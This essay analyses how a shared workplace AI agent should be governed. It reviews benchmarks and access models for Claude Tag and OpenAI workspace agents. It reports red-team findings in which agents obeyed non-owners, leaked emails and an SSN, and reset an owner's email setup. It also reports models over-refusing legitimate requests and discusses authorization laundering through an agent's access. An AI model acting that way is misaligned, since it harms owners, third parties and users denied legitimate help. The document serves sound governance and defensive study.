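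The scheduling results depend heavily on which model simulates the users. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3 in that role. Human raters gave a sample of the cases an average plausibility score of 4.2 out of 5, but real colleagues might help a confused agent more than simulated users do, or lose patience sooner.

### Written policies and outside checks

Writing the rules down did not consistently reduce these problems. Yang and colleagues gave the four models a verified list of users, roles and authority levels, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the changes for the other two were small enough to be chance.

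A perfect filter that removed every lower-ranking user's request before the model saw it raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B did not improve and may have got worse, perhaps because the filter also removed context the model needed.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved more of the work out of the model. Their system handles each round in four steps:

1. A program looks up what each user may see, before any model runs.
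2. A model writes a plan for each user, such as granting a request or refusing it and offering other help. It can't change anyone's permissions.
3. A separate run of the model answers each user, seeing only that user's conversation and plan.
4. A program checks the answers. It replaces any answer that contains text the user may not see, and sends back any answer that misses a requirement, such as a word limit.

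They compared this system with the ordinary Muses-Bench set-up, in which one model handles everybody in a single conversation.

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Requirements met under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6 to 100 | 59.7 to 98.9 | 87.0 to 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 to 100 | 71.5 to 99.2 | 85.1 to 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 to 100 | 69.7 to 99.1 | 58.1 to 92.3 |
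| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 to 100 | 25.7 to 58.9 | 30.9 to 78.1 |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the system's last step searches each answer for a list of secret strings, and the score counts a leak only if an answer contains one of those same strings. Before that step, DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2, hardly better than without the system. A paraphrased secret would pass both checks. Legal's ban on discussing unreleased features is hard to enforce by matching strings, since an agent could tell a customer that a feature will arrive "soon after Easter" without using any forbidden string.

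The gain in usefulness is more convincing. The search never blocked an answer to an authorized user, and separating the conversations seems to have stopped the model from refusing one person's legitimate request because of another's suspicious one. This fits what Yang and colleagues found when they tested each user alone.

Most of the improvement under conflict also came before the final check, when GPT-4.1 nano had reached 71.6. However, the planning model received the exact requirements that the scoring program would later test, which a workplace agent wouldn't have.

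The system uses many more model runs and much more text than the ordinary set-up, but it took 11% less time in a test with DeepSeek because it does the runs for different users in parallel. Fan and colleagues didn't test scheduling, in which an agent has to combine what different people have told it. Separate answers are also little help when several teams' rules apply to one email to a customer.

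### Loyalty to one principal

Li and Shi studied an agent that deals with another party on behalf of a single principal. Their benchmark has 75 cases, each with a briefing that contains private facts and limits. A second model plays the other party and tries to get information or concessions through flattery, repeated questions or false urgency. The agent fails if it leaks private information, makes a concession without permission or refuses a legitimate request.

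The study tested 13 models on 36 of the cases under three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole test five times. Nine models, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, failed in less than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models leaked something in 3% of runs but wrongly refused in 67%. The study didn't include a comparison on ordinary tasks, so it can't show whether dealing with a second party caused these refusals or whether the models were cautious in general.

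Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for the agent, based on more than 50 failures. One is to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines may be bargaining tactics. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% in a single round of tests, but they made models that already refused too much refuse even more. They also led the agent to mistake its own principal for the other party. In 12 cases designed to provoke this error, it wrongly refused the principal 9 times. Labelling each message with who would read the reply reduced this to 3, even when the other party tried to fake a label. Further training didn't solve the wider problem in small models, because the versions that leaked least still refused too much.

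Serving one principal loyally is simpler than serving several. Li and Shi's agent only has to identify which side it is on, while a shared agent may have obligations to everyone in the conversation. If the agent in the invented example treated legal as a stranger whenever it worked for sales, it would dismiss legal's warnings as tactics. The labels carry over to a shared agent, but it must also track which subjects each person speaks for.

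### Obeying people who are not the owner

Most of these tests state who has authority over the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a looser setting. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions.

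The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful. They listed and transferred files and ran commands for people their owners had never mentioned. One researcher told an agent that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails.

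Another agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Its refusal apparently depended on how the request was worded rather than on what the answer would contain.

A third case involved a conflict between two people. A non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account, and did so after the non-owner agreed twice. This destroyed the owner's email setup on the agent's machine, but the secret message remained on the mail provider's server.

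These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for failures, and the agents had few restrictions. Some attempts to cause them were unsuccessful. For example, the agents refused to help forge an email, and one refused to hand over its configuration files.

A shared agent is supposed to obey people who don't own it, since they are nearly all of its users, so "obey only the owner" would be the wrong lesson for a company. The agents failed to check whether the person asking was entitled to what they requested, and a colleague in a hurry could exploit that without meaning any harm.

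### How many instructions can a model follow?

Shared agents also accumulate instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500. As the lists grew, most errors were missing words rather than words in the wrong form. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models were also more likely to miss words near the end.

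Those figures are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun in which newer models included all 500 required words. When the test required 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 about half. Arize, which sells software for testing AI agents, notes that the test measures only whether words appear. Including one word never conflicts with including another, and a model can satisfy each instruction anywhere in the report.

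Models do worse as the number of varied rules grows. In one test by Eliav, which Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule once there were 80. Even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its answers, if its mistakes are independent. For the 39 instructions in Chakrabarti's median file, the figure is 14%, or 68% if the model follows each instruction 99% of the time. Real results should be better, because only some of an agent's instructions apply to any one email.

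How often the rules apply also affects how many a model can follow. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a list of words to replace in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing.

### How many levels of authority?

In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on instructions with up to 12 levels of authority, compared with five in OpenAI's Model Spec. Each competing instruction has a number, and the one with the lowest number wins. For example, a programming task might contain three conflicting rules for indenting code, each with its own number. To pass, the model must follow every winning instruction and write a program that works.

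Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. A model fails a task if it misses a single instruction, so these results aren't comparable with the Muses-Bench scores. A human check suggests that a model could pass at least about 80% of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ranking itself was the problem by keeping the number of winning instructions constant and adding losing ones. The models' pass rates fell by 7 to 24 percentage points when the number of conflicts rose from zero to as many as 11. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

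The format of the ranks also mattered. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks fell by 8.4 points when the highest number took priority instead of the lowest. Changing the numbers slightly without changing their order altered the result on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models. A company that labels its teams' instructions with numbers should test the exact format it plans to use. It would do better to avoid a long ranking, for instance by having software remove replaced instructions before they reach the model.

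### What fails most often?

Keeping boundaries is probably the weakest of the basic skills a shared agent needs. Five of the six models in the Muses-Bench table each failed to serve between 16% and 40% of authorized users, and some also disclosed information to the wrong people. The same models met at least 87% of the requirements when carrying out instructions. Choosing between instructions falls somewhere between these two skills, because models do it well with a clear ranking of a few people but badly with a long list of ranks. Scheduling scores are even lower, but scheduling combines several skills and depends on how the simulated users behave.

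Two boundary errors can affect an average score equally but have very different consequences. An employee whom the agent wrongly refuses can ask a person instead, but nobody can take back a salary figure once a colleague has read it. A company might reasonably prefer a model that refuses too often for salary data and one that is more willing to share for ordinary bug reports.

### What no test covers

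The tests cover short periods, not months of use. Muses-Bench conversations last at most ten rounds, and the Authorization Drift Benchmark and the shared-memory experiments cover a session or a few related requests. The closest evidence on accumulating instructions comes from SEQUOR, which Kutomanov also reviews. SEQUOR adds constraints one at a time over a 50-turn conversation, and models' accuracy falls by more than 40%. Replacing a constraint halfway through restores the original accuracy for a while, but accuracy then falls faster.

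A workplace agent's software can load all the standing instructions together at the start of each task. This could help, because the model doesn't have to find them in an old conversation, as it does in SEQUOR. In MMMT-IF, an earlier test that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points. But the workplace agent's instructions come from five teams with different responsibilities, some of whose members have left, which could make them harder to follow than SEQUOR's constraints.

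No test requires a model to follow different teams on different subjects and decide which subject a request belongs to. The access lists in Muses-Bench come closest, because the right to see a resource doesn't depend on rank, but each list covers one clearly named resource. The tests also rely on conflicts that researchers created and can label. They don't measure whether a model would notice a problem when no instructions contradict each other, such as blunt internal bug reports becoming risky once the same agent writes to customers.

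A company could test for role drift using its own agent's history. It would rebuild the instructions, tools and memory as they stood at the end of each month, then give every version the same requests, such as a customer's question about a release date and an engineer's request for a colleague's ticket count. Someone who knows the agent's approved role would judge the answers without knowing which month they came from. If the answers moved away from that role, the company could find the month the change began and look up what the teams had added.

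## Whose permissions should the agent use?

Since models often misjudge who may see what, a company should use software to limit what its agent can access. The software can apply the permissions of the person asking, the agent's own permissions, or only the permissions that both have. The third option is the safest for confidential data, but it doesn't suit scheduled work and blocks some services that a company wants. In shared Slack channels, Claude Tag and OpenAI's workspace agents mostly use the agent's own permissions, so people can get information through the agent that they couldn't open themselves.

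### Three access models

The agent can use the requester's permissions, the permissions the company has granted to the agent, or only the permissions that are in both sets.

Suppose a support worker in the invented example asks the agent for a customer's record in the sales database. The worker is allowed to see the customer's support plan and contact details, but not the discount that sales negotiated. The agent's account has had access to the whole record since month 4. The worker can also open their own payslip, which the agent's account can't open. A contractor in the same channel is allowed to see only support plans.

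| Item | Requester's permissions (*U*) | Agent's permissions (*G*) | Both (*U* ∩ *G*) | Both, posted in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negotiated discount | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worker's payslip | Yes | No | No | No |

If the agent uses the worker's permissions, it can't reveal the discount, but it can reach the payslip and everything else the worker can open. An instruction hidden in a customer's email could then do a lot of damage. If the agent uses its own permissions, it can't reach the payslip but can reveal the discount. Limiting the agent to what both sets of permissions allow prevents both problems.

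The last column adds a third condition, because everyone in a channel can read what the agent posts there. If *R*ⱼ is what member *j* may read and the channel has *m* members, the agent should post an item only if it is in

*U* ∩ *G* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₘ

The set of records that every member may read shrinks as the channel grows. If each of 30 members may read 95% of the records, and each member's restrictions are independent of the others', the agent could post only about 21% of the records. Colleagues on one team usually have similar permissions, so the real figure would be higher. The agent could also send the contact details to the worker in a private message, which the contractor wouldn't see.

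Even with the audience condition, the agent must still check the requester's permissions. If the worker asks the agent to change the discount, the agent should check whether the worker may change discounts, not what the rest of the channel may read.

Requiring both sets of permissions has two weaknesses. First, nobody is making a request when a scheduled report runs overnight. The software could use the permissions of whoever scheduled the report, but the report would then fail when that person left the company. Second, some services exist to do what the requester can't. Employees can't usually reset passwords in the company's login system, but a help-desk agent should be able to reset an employee's own password for them.

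The company can handle such cases by approving a narrow operation. Sales might let support find out whether a customer has a discount, but not how large it is. A tool that returns only "yes" or "no" would be safer than telling the agent to keep the amount secret, because the agent would never read the amount.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that has more authority than its caller and ends up using it for the caller. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that was allowed to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's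 permissions.

A shared agent with accumulated grants fits this description. When the support worker asks for the discount, the sales database allows the request because the agent's account has access. Sales arranged that access to improve replies to customers, but anyone who can instruct the agent can now use the access for other purposes. Permissions left over from finished tasks make this worse. An agent is also harder to secure than a compiler because people can phrase requests however they like.

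Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls the result "authorization laundering". In one example, a product manager who can't undo a software release directly gets the agent to do it. Borah works for a company that sells security for AI agents, but Anthropic describes the same property of its product.

### Claude Tag's agent identity

*Agent identity* is an access model where the agent uses its own accounts and permissions. In a Slack channel, Claude posts as the Claude app, proposes code changes through its own GitHub app, and uses accounts an administrator has set up in other services. The administrator sets baseline access for the workspace and can adjust it by channel. For example, Claude could have read-only access to a data warehouse in a general channel and write access in the data team's private channel.

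Anthropic gives two reasons for not having Claude act as the user. First, agents now schedule their own work and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. Second, when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a channel, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Anthropic adds that a channel without personal logins can't give people access to someone's private documents, and that revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere.

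The first reason is convincing for scheduled work, but a direct request has a known requester. The second is weaker, because software can check each person's permissions separately. Slack's own GitHub app does this by using the login of whoever gives the command, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). If two people contribute to one task, the software could allow only what both are allowed to do.

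Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow it. It calls this unusual but necessary for autonomous agents that serve a team. Joining a channel can therefore give someone access to new data. For public channels, Anthropic warns that the "join policy becomes the effective access control". An administrator can also set Claude's access for every channel whose name matches a pattern, so anyone who can rename a channel may be able to change what Claude can reach there.

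A channel gets every grant attached to it, to its workspace and to Slack as a whole. Removing a grant from the channel doesn't remove the ones it inherits. If the company in the example attached each team's tools to the workspace, every channel would have all of them by month 10.

The boundaries around private channels are firmer. Each private channel has its own access and memory, and the company Pluto Security tested whether people could get around this. When someone outside a private channel asked Claude to summarize it, Claude couldn't find it. A member who asked from another channel got nothing either. A fact Claude saved in a private channel also didn't turn up in a public one. But even when channels are kept separate, members of the same channel can have different rights in the sales database.

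An administrator can close that gap by letting the agent open only what the channel's least-privileged member may open, an option Anthropic mentions. Every member then has all the permissions in *G*, so the requester and audience conditions hold automatically. In the example, Claude could read only support plans while the contractor was in the channel. Somebody would have to review the setting whenever a person joined or changed jobs.

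Claude Tag adjusts Claude's access when a channel includes guests from outside the company. Claude is off by default in these channels. If an administrator turns it on, Claude still won't search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is present because, according to Anthropic, the results could include content the guest can't see. Claude Tag makes no similar adjustment for a colleague who can't open the sales database.

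### Generous access or least privilege?

In its launch advice, Anthropic said that the teams that benefit most from Claude give it broad access from the start and reduce it later. It argues that each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer.

The opposite approach is *least privilege*, a principle whose standard form Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job, which limits the damage from any mistake or attack, including unforeseen ones. Borah accordingly advises companies to start with read-only access and expand it only when there is evidence of need.

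For confidential data, it is better to give the agent narrow access at first, because people notice missing access much sooner than excess access. If the agent can't open a file it needs, someone will complain that day. If it can open too many, everything seems to work, so nobody sees a reason to reduce its access. Broad initial access makes more sense for material that nearly everyone in the company may already read, such as product documentation.

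Anthropic's other advice is more cautious. The same launch post recommends starting in a few channels, reading the audit trail and then extending access "one deliberate grant at a time". Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* recommends giving Claude read-only access to data warehouses and sales systems, and its own account in each service rather than an administrator's login.

However, the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors page applies in every workspace and channel unless the administrator restricts it. If the administrator had connected the customer database this way for sales in month 4, every team could have used it through Claude.

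Anthropic explains that a connection can reach whatever its account can reach, so an administrator who wants to limit Claude to certain records has to restrict the account inside the sales database. Instructing Claude not to reveal discounts isn't enough, because Anthropic describes such instructions as guidance, "not an enforced guardrail".

### What has changed since launch

Claude can now use members' personal connections in channels. Sébastien's *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, dates this change to 24 September 2026. If someone asks Claude to find a free slot in their calendar, Claude first shows a prompt that only they can see. If they agree, Claude uses their login, but only for their own request. A teammate who asks the same question can't use that login, and neither can scheduled work, according to Anthropic.

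This restores the requester's permissions alongside the channel's. Claude can use anything in either set for a single task, so its permissions are the union *U* ∪ *G* rather than the intersection. The support worker could still get the discount through the channel's connection to the sales database. To prevent that, the company would have to remove the shared connection and let people reach the database through their own logins.

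Posting the result can also reveal one person's data to the whole channel. Users can choose to approve every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, Claude holds back only results that look sensitive, such as pay records or customer information. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee" and says it doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access. Even a user who reviews each result may not know what every colleague is allowed to see.

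In June, Anthropic also announced plans for a user-level check that would follow the intersection model. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't describe this check, and Anthropic still lists as an advantage that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Tenable, which discussed the access model with Anthropic's security team, describes the planned check as optional. As announced, it would cover the requester's permissions but not the audience's.

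Customers can't easily add the check themselves. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a way for a company's systems to decide what Claude may do. Claude presents a signed digital token that identifies the organization and the agent. Each channel has its own agent in this system, so the company can give the sales channel different permissions from the support channel. But according to Anthropic, the token contains nothing about the person making the request, so the company's system can't use it to distinguish the support worker from the contractor.

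### How OpenAI's agents sign in

OpenAI lets the builder of a workspace agent choose how it signs in to each app. The agent can use an *end-user account*, where each person uses their own login, or an *agent-owned account*, where everyone shares one connection. End-user accounts come close to the intersection model, because the builder limits which apps the agent can use and each person's login limits what the agent can reach in each one.

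In Slack, however, all of an agent's connections must be shared. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run to authenticate each person. Suppose the company in the example first builds its agent in ChatGPT with end-user accounts, so the support worker can't see the discount. If the company then adds the agent to Slack, it has to switch to a shared connection, and the worker may be able to see the discount even though the worker's own permissions haven't changed.

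The shared connection might be someone's personal account. If a sales manager used their own login, colleagues could read and change whatever the manager could through the agent. OpenAI warns about this and recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. Administrators can control who may publish agents with shared connections.

| Product and setting | Whose permissions apply |
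|---|---|
| Claude in a channel | The agent's |
| Claude in a channel, with personal connections | The agent's, plus the requester's for their own task |
| Claude in a direct message, with a connected account | The user's |
| OpenAI agent with end-user accounts | The user's, within the apps the builder chose |
| OpenAI agent in Slack | Those of the shared account |
| Slack's own GitHub app | The user's |

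OpenAI also has controls on what an agent can do with its access. By default, the agent must ask before it changes anything in an app, for example by sending an email. A builder can also restrict particular actions, for instance by allowing emails only to addresses at one company. But these restrictions don't filter the data an app returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent that can't search for "confidential" could still receive an email containing that word through another search.

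### What the logs record

Giving the agent a separate account makes it easy to tell its actions from an employee's, but not to tell who asked the agent to act. Suppose a customer's discount leaks. The sales database's log shows that Claude's account opened the record, but the request could have come from support, sales or the contractor.

Sébastien's notes list an audit log of everything Claude did and who requested each task. But according to Anthropic, "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." The company would have to use other records to work out who requested what. Code changes link to the Slack thread where the request began, and scheduled tasks show who created them. Customers on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of Claude's sessions if they have enabled Anthropic's compliance tools.

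Administrators can also download a record of Claude's network requests, but Anthropic warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request. When Pluto Security had Claude create an issue on GitHub, the record didn't show the request because it left out GitHub traffic.

OpenAI says its compliance logs include changes to an agent, its runs and its calls to connected apps. For either product, a company investigating a leak would want a single log entry showing who made the request, in which channel, which account the agent used and which record it opened. That would help the company find the cause and correct the permissions, but only after the leak had happened.

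### What permissions can't settle

Personnel's request in month 9 could pass all these checks. Suppose personnel staff and the agent may both read bug tickets, and the agent posts the figures in a private channel that only personnel can see. The tickets are then in *U*, *G* and every member's *R*. But engineering set up the ticket system to fix bugs, and being allowed to read a ticket doesn't settle whether it should count in someone's performance review.

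Combining data raises the same problem. A sales manager may be entitled to see discounts, renewal dates and complaints, and could ask the agent which customers would be least likely to leave after a price rise. The agent needs no new permission to answer, but perhaps no one has approved using complaints to set prices. The access checks cover people, accounts and records, but not purposes, so someone with authority over prices still has to decide whether to use complaints this way.

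## When should a new use be approved, refused or given to a separate agent?

A company should approve a new use of its agent if someone with authority over the subject wants it and it fits with the agent's other work. The company should refuse a use that breaks the law, or that nobody with that authority will take responsibility for. If the use is worthwhile but would give the agent a risky combination of data, tools and duties, a separate agent is usually better.

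A company can make these decisions with a six-step procedure. Evidence from AI systems supports some steps, while others rest on analogies with human organizations.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a charter | Nobody can say what the approved role is | A few hours, and some arguments between teams | Mostly analogy |
| Name an owner and a deputy | Each team leaves oversight to the others | Part of one person's working week | Economic theory, and tests on teams of AI agents |
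| Compare each new mandate with the existing ones | Reasonable additions conflict or combine badly | More time per addition as the list grows | Arithmetic and analogy |
| Rerun tests after every change | A change spoils work that another team relies on | Computing, and someone to judge the answers | Evidence that results vary unpredictably between models and tasks |
| Put end dates on permissions and instructions | Old access and old rules pile up | Renewals, and work that stops when someone forgets one | Simulations, and studies of instruction files |
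| Review what the agent actually does | The role changes without a formal request | A few hours each quarter | Analogy |

### The charter and the owner

After legal's ban in month 7 of the invented example, the agent's charter might read: "The agent summarises bug tickets for engineering and drafts replies to customers for support. A support worker approves each reply. The agent doesn't discuss unreleased features or supply information for staff reviews. The head of support owns it." The exclusions matter most because, without them, personnel could argue in month 9 that a ticket count is just another summary.

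Anyone may propose a change to the charter, but the people who speak for the company on the subjects it affects have to approve it. They should approve the whole resulting role, not only the addition, because this distinguishes a deliberate change of role from creep.

The owner keeps the charter up to date, handles requests and answers for the result. The company has to set aside time for this.

Some evidence suggests that a written document works best together with one responsible party. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents build software that was supposed to meet a safety target. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent that had the authority to change any part of the software. This lead agent is only loosely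 comparable to a human owner, because it worked on a single project and didn't have to oversee anything for months.

### Checking a new mandate

The team that wants a new use could fill in a short form giving the purpose, the data and tools the agent needs, who will receive the results, who else the results affect, and when the mandate should end. The form should also give the reason for each instruction, because Chakrabarti's experiment suggests that recorded reasons make instructions much easier to delete later. Rules about the format of a team's own reports don't need a form.

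The owner then compares the request with every existing mandate. At three minutes per comparison, the tenth mandate takes about half an hour to check against the other nine, and the twentieth takes about an hour. A language model could do a first pass, but current tests don't show how well models spot problems between instructions that don't contradict each other.

Comparing mandates in pairs also misses problems that arise from three or more together. The owner can find many of these by listing what the agent reads and who receives its work, then checking each route from source to recipient. By month 10 the agent in the example reads bug tickets, customers' emails and the customer database, and its work goes to engineers, customers and personnel, which makes nine routes. The route from blunt internal tickets to customers opened in month 2, eight months before support asked for full answers.

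### Testing after each change

The company should keep a set of test requests for every mandate and rerun all of them whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, tools or model. If sales adds an instruction, the tests should include bug summaries, even though sales never uses them.

An agent's answers to the same request vary, so running each test once isn't enough. Suppose a new instruction makes the agent answer one kind of request wrongly 10% of the time. Five runs of that request have a 41% chance of showing the fault at least once, and twenty runs have an 88% chance. But running 30 test requests twenty times each produces 600 answers, too many for a person to read after every small change. A program can check the simplest requirements, such as whether a reply contains a release date, and a person can read a sample of the rest.

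A new model needs the same tests, since newer models sometimes do worse, as GPT-5.2 did on part of Muses-Bench. Anthropic also recommends retesting tasks when models change, because guardrails that helped an older model may hold back a better one.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, argues that companies should test the entire system continuously, including after changes to it, and that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. Anthropic similarly suggests having one agent do a task and another check it. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work didn't reliably make teams safer, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A second agent therefore can't replace an owner with the authority to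 fix the problems it finds.

### End dates and reviews

Permissions and demands should expire unless someone renews them, but a limit should stay in force after its end date, which should only prompt a review. If a report stops because nobody renewed it, its readers will complain and someone can restart it. If legal's ban on promising features lapsed while a lawyer was on holiday, the agent could start making those promises.

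An agent with 40 instructions, each up for renewal every six months, needs 80 decisions a year. The teams will soon renew everything without thinking unless the renewal notice includes information that prompts a review. It could show how often the agent has used a permission since the last renewal, so that teams can spot a connection nobody has needed for six months. Yu and colleagues' simulations of leftover access provide the strongest argument for end dates.

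None of these steps would catch a role that changes through use, for instance when people keep accepting the agent's suggestions, so the owner has to review the tasks the agent has done. Suppose 5% of its tasks fall outside the charter. A random sample of 50 tasks has a 92% chance of including at least one such task, and takes two and a half hours to read at three minutes per task. If only 1% of tasks fall outside the charter, the chance drops to about 40%, so the owner should also search the logs for rare but serious actions, such as opening personnel files.

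The sample should come from the software's logs and not from the agent's own account of its work, because an agent that has misunderstood its role won't report the misunderstanding. One engineering leader at Anthropic has agents compile a weekly report of "lessons & missteps", which is an easy way to find mistakes, but only those the agents have noticed.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents that gives similar advice. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and data from the start, setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action, testing agents before and after deployment, and training the people who use them. This is a regulator's view of good practice, so it doesn't show how well the steps work.

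The full procedure would be excessive for an agent that tidies meeting notes. A company could make do with a charter and an owner as long as the agent can't write to outsiders, open confidential records or affect anyone's job.

### The invented example again

Applied to the five later additions in the example, the procedure might have given these results.

| Month | Request | Decision | Condition |
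|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Support wants drafts of replies to customers | Approve | A support worker approves each reply, and the agent works from tickets without the internal remarks |
| 4 | Sales wants the customer database connected and upcoming features mentioned | Approve the connection, refuse the rest for now | The connection covers only the fields that replies need, and legal has to agree to any mention of features |
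| 7 | Legal bans statements about unreleased features | Approve | The owner deletes any instruction that the ban replaces |
| 9 | Personnel wants tickets closed per engineer | Refuse for now | Personnel first has to settle the legal questions and explain the use to engineers |
| 10 | Support wants full answers | Approve in different words | The agent addresses every question within legal's limits, and a person still approves each reply |

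Only one of the five uses is refused outright. The conflict between sales and legal would probably never have reached a customer, because in month 4 the owner would have asked legal about upcoming features. But the procedure would also have slowed everyone down. Sales would have waited for legal's answer, perhaps for weeks, and might have set up its own agent without telling anyone. Slow approval makes this likely, so the owner needs a deadline for answering requests.

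### Who may stop the agent?

Suppose legal learns on a Friday afternoon that the agent has promised a release date to several customers. Legal wants to stop the agent at once, but support has 200 emails waiting, and engineering needs bug summaries for a repair that night.

Pausing the agent should be easier than restarting it. A team that speaks for the company on a subject should be able to pause the agent's work on that subject without asking anyone. Legal could then halt replies about features, or all outgoing replies if the software can't filter them by subject, while the bug summaries continue. The owner, the deputy and the security team should be able to stop the whole agent. It should restart only if the owner and the team that wanted the pause both agree. If they disagree, a manager responsible for both can decide.

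This favours the team that wants to stop, because a mistaken pause usually loses a few hours of work, while the company can't withdraw what a customer has already read. The teams that depend on the agent still need protection. Sales could pause replies just to pressure legal, so any team that pauses the agent should record its reason, and the owner should confirm or lift the pause within a working day. Some tasks are dangerous to stop, such as warning customers who are losing data. For those, the company needs people who can take over, and it should practise the handover in advance.

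The agent also has to accept the stop. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on these principles. It planned to publish a revised version late that year, after a public consultation, and to use that version from 2027, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

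Even if a model is under a rule not to resist shutdown, a company still has to decide who may order one. Nadella wants an "authorized person" to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and compares this power to an emergency brake. The essay doesn't discuss who that person should be when several teams depend on the same model.

Nadella's argument about where to put the brake is more useful for a shared agent. He treats advanced models as insider risks, like powerful employees who might make a mistake or be manipulated by an attacker, so the controls have to sit outside the model. Stopping a shared agent should therefore mean cutting off its accounts and canceling its scheduled jobs. A chat message telling it to stop isn't enough, because the agent may be running other tasks in other channels. The software should also record how far each task had got. Otherwise, if someone stops the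 agent halfway through a batch of emails, nobody will know which customers still need a reply.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, also recommends that organizations assign responsibility for switching off AI systems whose results don't match their intended use. It recommends having ways to do this and making sure the people responsible understand their role.

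### New purposes in EU law

In the EU, some new uses need a formal decision regardless of the company's own procedure. Under the *purpose limitation* rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

Personnel's request in month 9 is a good test of the rule. Bug tickets show which engineer closed which fault, so they contain personal data, and the company collected them to repair its software. To judge whether staff reviews are compatible with that purpose, the company has to consider several factors listed in Article 6(4):

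- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the engineers
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the engineers
- any safeguards

Engineers wrote the tickets to get faults fixed and had little reason to expect the company to use them in staff reviews, which could lower their pay. Although the data aren't especially sensitive, the company would find this use hard to defend unless it had told engineers about it from the start. Asking for their consent probably wouldn't help, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

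The company has two easier options. It could give the personnel department totals for whole teams, if nobody can work out an individual's figures from them. Or it could make staff reviews a stated purpose for future tickets, establish a legal basis for that and tell the engineers before it starts. National employment law may add conditions, such as consulting employee representatives.

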